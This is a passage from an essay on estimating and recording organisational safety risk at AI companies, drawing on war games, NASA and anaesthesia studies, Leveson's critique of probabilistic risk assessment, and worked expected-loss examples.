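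These patterns deserve attention because they kept appearing, but the 43 sessions are not independent observations of how the world works. If a game's rules reward whoever develops powerful AI first, players will race in most sessions. People may also take risks in a game that they would not take if real lives were at stake. Organisers could learn more by changing one rule at a time. For example, the head of safety could have a veto over launches in half of the sessions and only an advisory role in the others. Any difference in outcomes would still come from players rather than real executives, but it would be easier to attribute to the veto.

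*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planners assumed that Democrats would gain strength in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI, but would struggle because the economy depends on AI investment and anyone can download many capable models. OpenAI said that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

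According to Curi, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that follow a disaster. That is sensible preparation for a political crisis, but it doesn't test whether a company can stop its own model. A more useful drill would begin at three in the morning, with the chief executive out of reach, and require staff to find someone with the authority to withdraw a model. Companies whose published frameworks name nobody for this duty would learn whether anyone has that authority in practice.

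Exercises can also reveal that a tool doesn't suit an emergency. Paté-Cornell describes one in which American officials responded to a simulated radioactive bomb in Seattle and a simulated biological attack at a Chicago airport. They needed to know where the radioactive cloud would go. Two government agencies had models for this, but the models were too conservative to predict the cloud's most likely path, perhaps because the agencies had built them for regulation. Similarly, a test designed to show that an AI model is below a danger threshold may not help its developer much in working out what thieves could do with a stolen copy.

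Language models can now play some of the roles in war games. *Lessons from Human-AI Teaming* (2025) describes a project by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. People play open-ended games alongside or against simulated characters. This makes games easier to repeat many times, but a simulated Chinese minister may reflect the model's training more than any real minister's thinking.

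### Can anyone put a number on office politics?

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis described earlier, objects to calculations like Paté-Cornell's and names Paté-Cornell in her 2005 report on NASA. Leveson and colleagues argue that such calculations treat an accident as a chain of events and so leave out feedback, such as the way success weakens safety work. They also think that turning everything into probabilities works badly for human decisions and social behaviour. They call their own work "risk analysis", which looks for what raises or lowers risk, as opposed to "risk assessment", which estimates how likely and severe an accident would be.

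The objection about feedback applies to the simple formula, but analysts can let the formula's numbers change over time, as in the example of the increasingly lenient authority. The objection to probabilities is harder to answer, because nobody can observe the chance that a frightened committee chair will stay silent, and a figure such as 60% can look like a measurement when it is a guess.

But managers make such guesses whether or not they write them down. If a product head cuts testing to gain $1 million in sales, and a failure would cost $100 million, the cut makes financial sense only if it adds less than one percentage point to the risk of failure. In the earlier example, it adds four points. The product head may never have thought about the figure, and colleagues can't challenge it unless someone states it.

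NASA's history shows what can happen when managers stop making estimates. Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, writes that the predicted risk of a fatal accident in the Apollo programme was so alarming that management ended risk analysis to avoid worrying the public. NASA then designed the shuttle without such analysis and accepted a high and unknown risk. Before the Challenger accident, managers still asserted that the risk was 1 in 100,000.

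Explicit estimates make wishful thinking easier to find, though the contractor's revision of the tile study shows that they don't prevent it. Paté-Cornell could explain what was wrong with the figure of 1 in 3,000 because she knew which tiles the contractor had counted.

Often a range is enough for a decision. In the testing example, the independent authority is safer whatever the exact numbers, as long as it shortens tests less often and shorter tests are more dangerous. Whether it is worth its cost depends on how much more dangerous they are. Suppose the authority costs $3 million a year, the company launches two models a year and a failure costs $100 million. The authority prevents $4 million of expected losses a year if shortened testing leaves a 5% risk of failure, but only $1 million if it leaves a 2% risk, so it is worth its cost only in the first case. The company should therefore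 concentrate on estimating the risk that shortened testing leaves.

The two approaches can be combined. In *On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis*, Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi (2007) used both system dynamics and probability calculations in a model of airline maintenance, but warned that, without agreed principles based on theory and evidence, all models of organisational risk look "equally good, or equally poor". Better data would help to tell them apart, but in 2014 Pence and colleagues found that the only datasets on the safety of whole organisations were surveys of how staff perceive safety.

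### What an AI company would need to record

Most of the useful facts already pass through a company's calendars, messages and meeting papers, but they are hard to use unless someone collects them consistently:

| Record | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| The planned and actual length of each test, and who approved any cut | How often people shorten tests under each arrangement |
| Faults found after launch, and which tests that model had missed | How much risk shortened testing adds |
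| Testers' objections, and what managers did about them | Whether doubts reach the people who decide |
| Incidents under investigation, and how long each has been open | Whether safety staff are falling behind |
| Applications to join safety teams, and resignations from them | Whether the teams still have standing |

No company launches enough models to measure the risk of disaster directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shortened testing raises the failure rate from 1% to 5%, at the usual level of statistical significance, a company would need about 280 launches with full testing and 280 with shortened testing. It can learn faster by counting common, less serious faults, much as Paté-Cornell counted weak bonds on space shuttle tiles instead of lost tiles. Several companies could also pool their records through an auditor who keeps them confidential.

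Incident counts based on staff reports need correcting for the incidents that staff don't report. Paté-Cornell's work on anaesthesia used a database of anonymous reports from Australian doctors. The first 1,000 reports included 80 cases in which a patient's breathing circuit had disconnected. The researchers assumed a reporting rate of 10%, which implied about 800 cases, or 7.2 in every 10,000 operations. If doctors had reported 20% of cases, the true rate would have been half as high. An AI company could estimate its own reporting rate by searching a sample of its agents' logs for incidents and checking what share of them staff had reported.

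People also report less when they fear punishment. *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, by Marais and Leveson, describes how American pilots' reports of near-collisions tripled when the aviation regulator gave them immunity, and fell to a sixth when it withdrew the immunity. The fall probably reflected pilots' reluctance to report more than any improvement in safety. A company whose incident reports drop sharply should check whether it has recently disciplined someone before concluding that its models have improved.

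Warning systems need records of false alarms as well. Suppose 2% of planned launches are dangerous, and a warning sign appears before 90% of those but also before 10% of the safe ones. Only about 16% of the warnings will precede a dangerous launch. Managers who don't know this may start to ignore the sign after a few false alarms, even though a launch with a warning is almost eight times as likely to be dangerous as an average one.

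Records should cover what happened as well as what someone ordered. Marais and Leveson describe an Air Force system with a pressure-relief valve and a backup. When an operator gave the command to open the first valve, the indicator lights came on, but they showed only that the valve had power. It had stayed shut, and because the operator saw no need to open the second valve, the system exploded. An AI company that logs an order to withdraw a model should also log whether any copies were still running an hour later.
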